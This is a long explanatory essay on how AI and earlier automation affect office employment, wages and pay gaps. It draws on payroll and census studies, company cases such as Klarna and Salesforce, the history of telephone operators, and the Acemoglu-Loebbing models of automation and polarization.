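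The timing also raises doubts about whether AI is the cause. US interest rates started rising in March 2022, and two studies that SIEPR cites found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT existed. Once the researchers controlled for influences such as interest rates, the decline in entry-level jobs was not notable until 2024. That later date fits an effect of AI better, because few companies could have replaced anyone with the AI of 2022.

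ADP's clients are also not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment at these firms grew 13 percentage points more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In a national survey by the Census Bureau, the gap was only 2 points, which could be due to chance. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than the rest. Some young people who could not get office jobs at banks and insurers may have found them in hospitals and town halls, although changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the discrepancy.

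Broader measures of the labour market show little effect from AI. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. In Census Bureau data only 5 percent of firms report that AI has affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. These figures are consistent with the payroll study, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample and even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total.

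Researchers in Denmark can run a stricter test because they can link surveys to official records of individual workers' jobs and earnings. Economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked the two for eleven exposed occupations, including office clerks and customer support. AI changed how workers spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put any economic effect at less than 1 percent. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when workers mostly used chatbots as helpers and reported saving only about 3 percent of their working time. They cannot show what happens when an employer hands a whole queue of customer enquiries to AI.

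### Pay in exposed jobs

Employers could also gain from AI by paying people less. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares wages in occupations where people use Claude heavily with wages in other occupations, before and after 2023. Its data cover 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. The paper reports a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the heavy-use occupations and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3 percent among service workers. There was no significant effect for top earners.

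The phrase "decline in wage growth" is ambiguous, but the authors also estimate the income lost at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 each, or 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary, so they seem to mean that pay is 6.7 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. If they are right, pay gaps could widen without anyone changing jobs, because low-paid workers' pay would fall further behind.

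The evidence for such a large effect is thin. Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as heavily exposed, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. Splitting those 11 by pay level leaves only a few in each group, so one occupation with a bad year could produce a figure like 24.3 percent.

Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, told CNBC that the sample was too small for a convincing conclusion. He added that if AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings on other workers. Exposed jobs would then look worse by comparison partly because pay elsewhere had risen. Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had noticeably changed wages in any industry or group. But he expected that AI might eventually lead more to lower pay than to lost jobs in the United States, where people change jobs often and the safety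 net is weak.

The ADP records show a smaller effect on pay so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in young people's employment. Base pay excludes overtime and bonuses, so these records would miss any cuts to them. Employers also rarely cut the wages of existing staff, so pay may be slow to adjust.

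Customer service wages grew slightly faster than the typical occupation's between 2019 and 2025, which also does not suggest a collapse. But much of that period predates useful AI, and the average wage would also rise if companies stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. Drawing on Autor and Thompson's theory, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking easy tasks in some jobs and expert tasks in others, so that its effects on wages cancel out.

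### What companies did with their support staff

Company announcements are more dramatic than the statistics. Klarna, the Swedish company behind the claim about 700 agents, reported in February 2024 that its assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant.

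In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The staff union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking people to work overtime. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs.

The largest of these cuts was at Salesforce, an American software company. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company moved some of the roughly 4,000 affected workers to other jobs rather than laying them off. Salesforce sells the kind of AI it credits for the reduction, so it has a reason to advertise the number.

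Economists and some industry leaders are sceptical of such claims in general. SIEPR suggests that some of the layoffs companies attribute to AI are really meant to free up cash for AI investment or to undo overhiring during the pandemic. The three cases show that companies do try to replace support agents and sometimes misjudge how many they can do without. They cannot show how common this is, because companies can stop hiring without announcing it.

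### When higher demand saves jobs

The productivity effect can save jobs even in the occupation that AI automates. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this only happens if customers buy much more when prices fall.

How much demand must grow to preserve jobs depends on how much labour the technology saves. If AI lets each agent handle twice as many enquiries, the number of enquiries has to double for every agent to keep a job. A contract call centre that sells its agents' time might achieve this by cutting its price. If wages were its only cost, it could halve its price per call, and its clients would then have to buy twice as many calls.

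For most companies, however, customer service is a cost of selling something else. Suppose support accounts for 5 percent of a bank's costs. Halving that cost lowers total costs by 2.5 percent, and even if the bank passes on all of the savings, customers will not do twice as much banking because it is 2.5 percent cheaper. The same applies to claims processing and to bookkeeping, where a company needs only so many entries in its accounts, however cheap they become.

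Demand for support can still grow in other ways. People may ask for help more often when they no longer have to wait on hold, and companies may offer a telephone line to customers they used to send to a web page. But this saves agents' jobs only if enough of the extra enquiries need a person, because companies can handle the rest by adding computing power instead of staff.

SIEPR cites a study in which firms that adopted business AI tools expanded employment by 10 percent over the next two years, with the heaviest spenders driving the increase. But growing firms may be readier to buy new technology, and they may take business from competitors that then shrink. The figure also covers all employees, so a firm could hire more salespeople and fewer clerks.

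Online freelancing shows what can happen when demand does not keep up. Demand for freelance skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Clients can switch to AI from one job to the next without having to dismiss anyone or wait for anyone to leave. Office employment would respond more slowly to the same pressure.

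## Where displaced office workers go

The third step of the argument is that most people who lose routine office jobs end up in work that pays less. Many economists came to this view by comparing places. Jaimovich and Siu describe research by David Autor and David Dorn, who found that in US local labour markets with more routine work in 1980, the share of workers without degrees who held jobs such as cleaning, care and food service grew more by 2005. This could have happened because clerks became cleaners, or because clerks kept their jobs until they retired and the young people who might have replaced them became cleaners. Researchers have to follow individual people to find out which happened.

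A displaced clerk can take a lower-paid job or stop working, and a young person who would once have become a clerk may never be hired as one. AI has not yet displaced enough clerks for anyone to trace where they went, so most of the evidence comes from earlier technologies.

### Telephone operators and the dial

In 1920 about 2 percent of working American women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Employers wanted a pleasant voice and patience with irritable customers, and paid operators about as much as typists. AT&T then began installing mechanical switches, which let callers dial themselves. By 1940, 60 percent of its telephones had dials.

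Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched to dial telephones at different times. They studied 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched by 1940. The changeover took a few minutes, and the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

These women are hard to trace from one census to the next because most of them changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to find about 27,000 operators in the census taken ten years later. They compared operators in cities that had switched with operators in cities that had not. They also compared the operators with women of similar age and background who lived in the same neighbourhoods and did other work.

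Operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone company operators a decade later. Most operators left within a few years anyway, often to marry, so the drop is small in percentage points but equals about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed.

Operators over 25 were the most likely to stop working. The dial made them about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job ten years later, which accounts for more than half of the displacement in this age group. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

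Many of the operators who kept working moved to lower-paying occupations. Across all ages, their occupations typically paid women about 5 percent less than those of operators from cities without the dial. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have fallen by at least a tenth of the full ranking of occupations by pay. The census did not ask about earnings until 1940, so these figures are based on each occupation's typical pay and would not show whether a woman did the same job for less money.

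In a survey from the time, the US Women's Bureau contacted 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices and on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed for a while and were earning less than before.

### The young women who never became operators

Women who reached working age after their city switched did much better. They were just as likely to have a job as young women elsewhere, and no more likely to be married or at school. The table shows how the dial changed the kinds of work they did.

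| Effect of the dial on young working women | Ages 16 to 20 | Ages 21 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share working as telephone operators | −1.88 points | −1.16 points |
| Share working as typists or secretaries | +0.49 points (could be chance) | +0.55 points |
| Share working in restaurants | +1.20 points | +0.44 points |
| Typical pay of their occupations | −1.9% | −0.2% (could be chance) |

The labour market adjusted well for women in their early twenties but less well for teenagers, who ended up in slightly worse-paid occupations on average. For both age groups together, growth in restaurant work offset about half of the lost operator jobs, and growth in secretarial work only about a third. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, although their data could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

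The productivity effect does not explain why so many other jobs were available, because telephone companies usually raised their prices when they introduced the dial, and the dial saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence of the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks restore demand for labour. But in cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch.

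Office work was also expanding rapidly at the time. About 20 percent of American women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50 percent did by 1950. A young woman who could not become an operator could learn to type instead. Today's customer service agents have less reason to expect an opening in the claims department, because AI can do much of that work too. More workers could also be affected this time, since about one in nine American workers now has an office or administrative job.

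### Some routine workers move up

The operators all lost the same job at about the same time, but most routine workers have left their occupations more gradually, and many went on to better-paid work. Matias Cortes used a survey that has followed the same American families since 1968 to track about 6,000 male heads of household of prime working age between 1976 and 2007. He found that the more able routine workers, judged by their earning power, tended to move into managerial, professional and technical jobs, while the less able were more likely to move into low-paid manual jobs.

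Pay gaps can widen in this case even if office workers' average pay doesn't fall. In the ten-worker example, suppose one of the five office workers rises to 100 and another falls to 20. The Gini goes from 0.300 to 0.348, the same as when two office workers both fall to 20. The third step of the argument is therefore stronger than necessary to show that the Gini rises, but it matters a great deal for whether clerks end up poorer.

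Staying in a routine job had a cost as well. In *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, Cortes reports that men who stayed had slower long-run wage growth than men who left, including those who went into lower-skilled manual work. A clerk would not necessarily gain by becoming a cleaner, because faster growth from a lower starting wage can still leave someone worse paid, and people who choose to change jobs usually have a reason to expect it will work out. The sample is also a poor match for office work, since most clerks are women and Cortes studied men.

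Grouping workers by their own pay, rather than by their occupation, gives a more optimistic picture of the whole workforce. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn sorted American workers into bands of hourly pay that stayed fixed after adjusting for inflation. Since 1973 the share of workers in the middle band has fallen, but the share in the top band has risen strongly and the share in the bottom band has fallen slightly. They also found that low-paid occupations increased their share of employment only between 2002 and 2012, and that the apparent earlier growth came from changes in how statisticians coded occupations.

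If many workers had fallen out of the middle band, the bottom band would probably have grown. But the bands measure what wages can buy, so a worker whose pay rises slowly can leave the bottom band and still fall further behind the median. The bands also don't track individuals, so new graduates could account for growth in the top band while former clerks moved down.

### Why losing an occupation costs more than losing a job

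A typical bookkeeper earns $7.26 an hour more than a typical shop worker. If that difference is what employers pay for knowing how to keep accounts, a bookkeeper whose employer goes bankrupt can recover most of it by finding a similar job at another firm. But if AI takes over bookkeeping everywhere, no firm will pay for that knowledge. The bookkeeper will then have only the skills that other occupations can use, and may have to start on the same wage as someone with no office experience.

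In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), economists Braxton and Taska used the skills listed in online job ads to measure how much technology had changed each occupation in the United States. They found that technological change accounted for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. Workers who lacked the skills required for new jobs in their old occupation moved to occupations where they could still use their old skills, but they earned less there.

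*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews other studies with similar findings. In one, workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable to other jobs had earnings losses 1 to 4 percent smaller after displacement. In another, displaced workers who moved to jobs that demanded more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, but those who moved to jobs that demanded less skill never did.

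Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, used Swedish registers to estimate how much each worker would lose by moving to their best alternative occupation. Routine workers with good alternatives were the most likely to leave, and their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar people who had started in non-routine jobs. Specialists, whose alternatives were worse, mostly stayed in their occupations and had slower wage growth. A count of people who changed jobs would leave out these specialists, who were among the losers.

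The most reassuring estimate also comes from Sweden. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2019) followed workers from 1986 to 2013 and compared people whose occupations shrank with similar people whose occupations did not, accounting for differences in cognitive and other skills. On average, people in shrinking occupations earned at most 2 to 5 percent less over the whole period. They earned less while in work, spent fewer years employed and more time unemployed or retraining.

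The worst-paid people in each shrinking occupation lost more than the average worker, up to 8 to 11 percent of their pay over 28 years. That is between two and three years' pay, compared with roughly seven to seventeen months' pay for the average worker. This fits with what Cortes found, because in both countries the people who already earned the least in a declining occupation had the worst prospects.

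Applying the Swedish average to clerks whom AI displaces would be risky, because the average covers everyone who started in a shrinking occupation, including people who retrained, moved on early or kept their jobs. People who are laid off may do much worse. *Consequences of job loss for routine workers* (2022) notes that little research has examined routine workers who lose their jobs involuntarily, and that theory suggests they should do worse than other displaced workers. Sweden also had nearly three decades to adjust, and AI could make clerical jobs decline faster.

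### Occupations that shrink because few people join

The third route may explain more of the decline in routine jobs than the other two together. Jaimovich and Siu, working with Cortes and others, found in US survey data from the late 1980s onwards that most of the fall in routine employment came from a drop in the number of people joining routine occupations, especially from unemployment or from outside the labour force. Most of this drop was among people in their twenties and early thirties.

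Many of the people who would once have taken these jobs ended up in low-paid work or out of work. Cortes and colleagues found that much of the rise in both came from the groups who used to do routine work, mainly men with less education and women with a moderate level of education. This supports the argument's account of where displaced workers go. However, in their model of the labour market, advances in automation alone explained only a small part of these changes.

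The clearest evidence on the three routes comes from France. In *The Anatomy of Polarization*, Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues (2026) used administrative records that follow about 1.9 million workers between 1984 and 2021. They divided all jobs into three groups: the best-paid (managers, professionals and technicians), the middle (clerical, supervisory and production workers) and the lowest-paid (service workers and labourers). For each year they counted moves between the groups and into and out of employment.

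Routine jobs kept a fairly stable share of French employment until 1994 and then declined. Before 1994, more people moved into routine jobs from non-employment than moved the other way, which added about 0.25 percentage points a year to the share. After 1994, these flows slightly reduced it. Nearly all of the change was in routine office jobs, where the yearly gain from these flows fell from 0.80 points to 0.04.

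People already in routine jobs in France kept moving into the best-paid group. The net flow each year was just over half a percentage point of employment, both before and after 1994, and workers without a degree made up 76 percent of it. More people moved from the lowest-paid group into routine work than the reverse. The lowest-paid group grew because people joined it from outside employment. Cerina and colleagues conclude that routine workers were not displaced downwards.

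That conclusion is a little too strong. These are net flows, so they hide clerks who became cleaners if more cleaners became clerks. A clerk who loses a job, spends a year out of work and then becomes a cleaner is also hard to spot, because the records list the exit from employment and the later move into the lowest-paid group separately. But if this had been common, more routine workers would probably have left employment after 1994, and the rate at which they left fell.

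The French and American studies suggest that the third step applies to a minority of the people affected. When computers took over office tasks, they usually reduced the number of people who became clerks rather than pushing existing clerks into jobs such as cleaning. Recent US payroll data suggest a similar pattern so far, with companies hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI but keeping their older staff.

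AI could be harder on existing clerks for two reasons. First, the French clerks who moved up could do so because demand for managers, professionals and technicians kept growing, but AI can also do some of the tasks in those jobs, so there may be fewer of them to move into. Second, companies that have avoided layoffs while business is good may make them in the next recession, when other employers are not hiring. Jaimovich and Siu report that 88 percent of the fall in US routine employment, relative to population, happened within a year or so of a recession.

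### Which exposed workers would find it hardest to adapt

Manning and Aguirre tried to estimate how many Americans would struggle if AI did take their jobs. They scored 356 occupations, which cover about 96 percent of the workforce, on four things:

- how much money a typical worker could draw on quickly, after subtracting unsecured debts such as credit card balances
- how similar the job's skills are to those of other jobs
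- how densely employment is packed into the places where these workers live
- how many of the workers are 55 or older, which counts against the occupation

They converted each measure into standard deviations from the average, weighted all four equally, and ranked the occupations by the result. They then compared this ranking with estimates of how many of each occupation's tasks language models could speed up.

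The most exposed quarter of the workforce contains 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations that score above the median for capacity to adapt, such as marketing managers and financial analysts. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, work in occupations that score in the bottom quarter for that capacity.

Those 6.1 million people work in only ten occupations, and about nine in ten of them do clerical work. The largest groups are 2.5 million general office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, and 831,000 medical secretaries. Women make up 86 percent of the total, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary for the Brookings Institution by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026). The total excludes customer service representatives and bookkeeping clerks, two of the most common examples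 in discussions of AI and office work. It includes insurance sales agents, so a customer service representative who moves into selling insurance, one of the few better-paid jobs that do not require a degree, may soon have to move again.

Manning and Aguirre say that the figure of 6.1 million is not a forecast of job losses. It also doesn't measure how many people would take a pay cut if they lost their jobs. Savings make up a quarter of the score, and they help people pay the rent while they look for work, but the evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs is weak. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer without noticeably raising their next wage. Age is more relevant, because many older people who lose a job never find another. Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those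 aged 35 to 44.

The measure of transferable skills probably makes clerks look more adaptable than they would be if AI spread through offices quickly. It is an average of how similar a job is to every other job, with more weight on large and growing occupations:

transferability = Σ (employment × similarity × (1 + projected growth)) ÷ Σ (employment × (1 + projected growth))

An occupation that official projections show shrinking by 10 percent over ten years still gets 90 percent of the weight it would get if its size were stable. A secretary therefore gets almost full credit for being able to do a general office clerk's job, even though AI could take over both. The Brookings summary acknowledges that most research on job loss covers local events such as a factory closing, and that people's personal advantages may count for less when AI affects a whole group of related occupations at once.

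### A consultancy's projection of job moves

In McKinsey's *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that by 2035 automation could remove the equivalent of 36 million US jobs, while economic growth and AI create more than 40 million. Much of this change would happen within occupations, but about 11 million people, or 7 percent of employees, might have to move from a declining occupation to a different one. That number could range from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast companies automate.

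McKinsey's researchers sorted the possible moves by difficulty. Only one worker in seven has a direct path, which leads to a growing occupation with little retraining and no loss of income. If that share applies to the 11 million, about 1.6 million people have such a path. Almost half face an "unpaved path", with large skill gaps, lower wages or extra qualifications to obtain. The rest would need to learn a fair amount or accept a pay cut.

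This is much gloomier than the finding that 70 percent of highly exposed workers have above-average capacity to adapt, but the two estimates cover different people. Manning and Aguirre included millions of professionals whose jobs AI might change without eliminating. McKinsey counted people in occupations it expects to shrink, and more than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lowest two fifths of the pay range. Both estimates come from models rather than records of what people did after losing jobs to AI.

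McKinsey also expects about 60 percent of job growth to be in the best-paid two fifths of jobs, mostly in health care, construction and management. If former clerks got those jobs, the third step of the argument would be wrong. But about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A 50-year-old secretary may need a wage long before qualifying as a nurse, and an employer can hire a new graduate sooner. Shops, restaurants and care homes rarely ask for a qualification and are usually hiring, because many of their staff leave each year.

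## What losing middle tasks does to everyone's wages

Office automation can have ripple effects on the pay of people who have never worked in an office. Some former clerks compete with supervisors rather than shop assistants, so better-paid workers could lose pay too. But the fourth step of the argument depends on the best-paid workers keeping the pay they had. To check that, economists need a model of how workers at every pay level compete for tasks, because wage statistics combine the ripple effects with everything else that affects pay.

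### Three groups of workers

The simplest such model, from Acemoglu and Autor's *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), has three groups of workers, with low, middle and high skills, and a long list of tasks ranked by complexity. More skilled workers' advantage over less skilled ones grows with the complexity of the task, so the low-skilled do the simplest tasks, the high-skilled do the most complex, and the middle group does the rest. At the border between two groups, either group can do the task at the same cost.

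Suppose the ten workers from the first section do 92 tasks in total, and customers spend 5 on each task. The three low-paid workers do 12 tasks, the five office workers do 40 and the two managers do 40, so the wages in the three groups are still 20, 40 and 100. Machines then take over 10 of the office workers' tasks.

| | Low-paid worker | Office worker | Manager | Manager ÷ office worker | Office worker ÷ low-paid worker |
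|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Machines take 10 office tasks | 20 | 30 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Office workers take over 1 simple task and 2 complex ones | 18.3 | 33 | 95 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Cheaper production raises spending on every task by 10% | 20.2 | 36.3 | 104.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The second row shows the displacement effect. Office workers now cost less to employ, so employers give them a few tasks from the edges of the other two groups' work. This ripple effect spreads part of the loss to everyone. The productivity effect in the last row raises all wages by the same percentage. By the end, only the office workers earn less than at the start, so they are further behind the group above them and closer to the group below.

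The pay gap between the top and the bottom could widen or narrow, depending on whether former clerks compete mainly with shop assistants or with supervisors. In this example, managers initially earn 5 times as much as low-paid workers and end up earning 5.2 times as much, because low-paid workers lose one task in 12 and managers only one in 20. If the office workers had taken all three extra tasks from the managers, the ratio would have fallen to 4.6.

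This model has two limits. With only three groups, it treats a bookkeeper and a data entry keyer as the same kind of worker. It also assumes that machines take the middle tasks, without explaining why they would.

### Why machines start in the middle

In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) remove both limits. They rank workers continuously from least to most skilled and tasks from simplest to most complex. Machines, which they call capital, can do any task but are better at some than others. Each task goes to the cheapest producer. A worker's cost per task is the wage divided by the number of tasks the worker completes, and a machine's is its price divided by the number it completes.

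The invented numbers below show how this can put machines in the middle.

| Task | Worker's hourly wage | Cost with a worker | Cost with a machine | Cost if the machine's price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a restaurant table | $15 | $1.50 | $2 | $1 |
| Processing an insurance claim | $24 | $6 | $4 | $2 |
| Negotiating a contract | $60 | $600 | $1,500 | $750 |

At first, only the work of handling the claim is worth automating. People still handle the contract because the machine is bad at it. A machine could clear the table, but people still do it because their labor costs so little. Brynjolfsson and Unger made the same point about doormen and nannies.

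Autor had instead argued that simple jobs survived because they rely on tacit knowledge that programmers could not turn into rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this kind of knowledge with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". Acemoglu and Loebbing regard the two explanations as complementary, since a machine that does a task poorly costs more per task, and low wages make it harder for the machine to undercut workers. But the explanations have different implications for AI, because modern AI learns from examples, which weakens the protection that tacit knowledge gives, while low wages protect a job only until the machine becomes cheap enough.

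Acemoglu and Loebbing prove that the first tasks to be automated always lie between the simplest and most complex tasks if two conditions hold. Just above the simplest task, the machine's productivity must rise faster with complexity than the least skilled worker's. Close to the most complex task, the most skilled worker's productivity must rise faster than the machine's. They also assume that once the machine's advantage over a given worker starts to fall as tasks get more complex, it does not rise again, which keeps the automated tasks in one unbroken range.

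As machines get cheaper, the range of automated tasks expands to include both simpler and more complex ones. In the table, halving the machine's price makes it worth clearing tables by machine too. Once the range reaches the simplest task, interior automation becomes what Acemoglu and Loebbing call low-skill automation.

### What a minimum wage does

A minimum wage can cause that change even if the machine doesn't improve. If the law requires $21 an hour for clearing tables, each table costs $2.10 to clear by hand, and the $2 machine becomes cheaper. A minimum wage can therefore shift automation from clerks to the lowest-paid workers.

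Good evidence shows that employers respond this way, although most of it concerns machinery. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) compares similar US manufacturers on either side of state borders and finds that a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage increases robot adoption by roughly 8 percent relative to the average. Inventors respond as well. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) links patents to wages in the countries where each inventing firm's customers operate, and finds that a 1 percent rise in low-skill wages leads to 2 to 5 percent more automation innovation.

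Acemoglu and Loebbing estimate the effect of raising the US minimum wage from $10.35 an hour, the average across states in 2022, to about $16. Pay rises by up to 10 percent at the bottom and falls by up to 5 percent at the top, making wages much more equal. But total employment falls by about 10 percent, and all the job losses are at the bottom. Measured pay gaps would shrink partly because wage statistics would leave out the low-paid people who lost their jobs.

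A shortage of low-skilled workers has a similar but milder effect. In the model, removing a tenth of the workers in the bottom fifth of the pay range, and a smaller share of those just above, raises low wages by about 3 percent and lowers top wages by just over 1 percent. The shortage also gives employers more reason to automate simple tasks. Something similar happened on American farms when the government ended a guest-worker programme for Mexican farmhands, and growers replaced about half a million of them with machinery.

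### Why pay gaps widen above the automated tasks and narrow below

The main result is about how pay changes when machines get a little cheaper and automation is still limited to middle tasks. It follows in four steps.

1. At each edge of the automated range, a worker and a machine can do the task at the same cost. When the machine's price falls by 10 percent, the worker at the edge has to accept 10 percent less or find other tasks.
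2. Workers just above the range move to more complex tasks, and workers just below it move to simpler ones. Both groups compete with the people already doing those tasks, who move further out in turn.
3. A little extra skill makes a big difference to how well someone does a complex task and a small difference to how well they do a simple one. Workers above the range are now in tasks where skill matters more, so the pay differences among them grow. Workers below it are in tasks where skill matters less, so the differences among them shrink.
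4. The productivity effect leaves the ratios between wages unchanged.

The worker at the point where the two groups meet therefore loses the most relative to others, and everyone else does better the further they are from that point. The three-group model gives the same pattern, but only because it assumes that machines take over the middle group's tasks. In the newer model, the pattern holds for any two workers on the same side of the automated range.

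As in the ten-worker example, the gap can narrow while low-paid workers' pay falls, as long as higher-paid workers' pay falls by more. The ranking of workers also stays the same in this model, so a clerk who earned more than a shop assistant before automation does not earn less than the assistant afterwards. Competition from machines can widen gaps by pushing down the pay of people who do similar work, even if no displaced workers move to worse-paid occupations, which is the third step of the argument.

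Some workers who have to change tasks can move up to more complex work, because the dividing point between the lower and upper groups can shift. Acemoglu and Loebbing compare this with German manufacturers, which retrained some blue-collar workers and promoted them to technical jobs after installing robots.

Whether some workers lose in absolute terms depends on how much automation there has already been. In the model, the average wage always rises because machines are available at a fixed cost and competition passes all the gains from cheaper machines on to workers as a group. The fixed cost is a generous assumption, and Acemoglu and Loebbing note that wages would do worse if machines became more expensive to supply as firms bought more of them. Even under this assumption, workers close to the dividing point lose in real terms in the early stages of automation. Making machines cheaper saves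 little when they do only a few tasks, so the productivity effect is small. Once they do many tasks, the same price cut saves much more and can eventually raise everyone's pay.

Some workers may lose even then. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who competed with automatic machines would have to accept the economic conditions of slave labour. Acemoglu and Loebbing show that his warning is too broad, because most people have strengths that differ from the machine's. But it applies to anyone whose strengths and weaknesses almost exactly match the machine's, if such people exist.

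### Fitting the model to the United States

To estimate the size of these effects, Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted the model to the US wage distribution of 1980 and then lowered the cost of machines by 79 percent, matching the fall in the real cost of equipment and software between 1980 and 2016. They chose the model's settings to match Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier estimates of automation's effect on pay gaps over this period.

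The estimates are in logarithms, which turn ratios into differences that can be added. A rise of 0.16 in the log gap means the ratio is about 17 percent higher.

| Percentiles compared | Estimated change in log pay gap from automation | Change in the model | Estimated change in the pay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th and 50th | +0.16 | +0.16 | +17% |
| 50th and 30th | +0.03 | +0.03 | +3% |
| 30th and 10th | −0.02 | −0.01 | −2% |

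Most of the change is in the upper half of the pay range. A worker at the 90th percentile earned 1.95 times the median hourly wage in 1980, and automation alone would have raised that to about 2.29 times. In the lower half, workers near the 30th percentile lost ground to both the median and the 10th percentile. These two changes almost cancel out, so the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile barely changes.

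The worst-hit workers were near the 30th percentile of pay, not the median, so "middle" tasks in this literature are mostly lower-middle-paid. That fits today's office jobs quite well, since data entry keyers are now near the 30th percentile and customer service representatives near the 40th. If AI repeated the pattern exactly, both groups would be close to the point of greatest loss, and bookkeepers, who are at the median, would lose slightly less.

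The fitted settings also show how small a reshuffling of tasks can open a large gap. If tasks run from 0 to 1 and workers are ranked from 0 to 1, the change in the log pay gap between two workers is:

change in log pay gap = 8 × difference in rank × average move up the task scale

The 50th and 90th percentiles differ in rank by 0.4, so a change of 0.16 requires these workers to move up the scale by an average of only 0.05 (8 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.16).

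Acemoglu and Loebbing chose the model's settings to produce the close match in the table, so the match is not a successful prediction. The model did less well on automation's effect on the median wage, which they had not aimed to match. It puts the effect at a rise of about 0.3 log points, or 35 percent, while the original estimates put it near zero. Acemoglu and Loebbing attribute the difference to "deepening", in which machines get better at tasks they already do, raising productivity without displacing anyone. The original estimates probably leave out this effect, which the model includes.

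The result for the upper half is also less sensitive to the model's assumptions than the result for the lower half. The gap between the 90th and 50th percentiles widens by 0.13 to 0.19, depending on how easily one task can substitute for another and on the price index for machines. The change in the gap between the 50th and 30th percentiles ranges from −0.03 to +0.08, so even its direction is uncertain.

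### The AI scenario

Acemoglu and Loebbing first ask what would happen if the cost of machines fell by another 79 percent. Pay would polarize again, but the automated range would move closer to the simplest tasks than it did between 1980 and 2016. More of the displacement would fall on low-paid workers, and inequality would rise more than it did in that period. Wages at the bottom would still rise in absolute terms, but without deepening they would fall considerably.

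Acemoglu and Loebbing then model AI as a different kind of improvement. Plotted across the scale of tasks, the machine's productivity relative to the median worker's forms a hill that peaks at the tasks machines do best. Cheaper machines raise the whole hill. In the AI scenario, the peak stays at the same height and the slopes become gentler, so machines improve at tasks they used to do badly and hardly improve at the ones they already do. Their reasoning is that companies have had good software for payroll and stock records for decades, and generative AI adds more in tasks that older software could not do. To make the two scenarios comparable, they flatten the hill just enough to produce the same gain in total output as the 79 percent fall in costs.

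Pay polarizes both when machines get cheaper and when AI advances, but with AI, low earners do worse and top earners do better. Much of the gain from cheaper machines comes from tasks that machines already do, so it displaces nobody. With AI, the same gain has to come mainly from machines taking over new tasks, so more workers are displaced for each dollar of extra output.

Most of that displacement happens near the bottom because, with the fitted settings, machines are most productive about a sixth of the way up the task scale. Automation that spreads equally in both directions from that point soon reaches the simplest tasks but is still far from the most complex ones. The best-paid workers keep their tasks and gain from the rise in output. Tasks in the model are complements, so when routine work becomes cheap and plentiful, firms want more of the complex work that goes with it.

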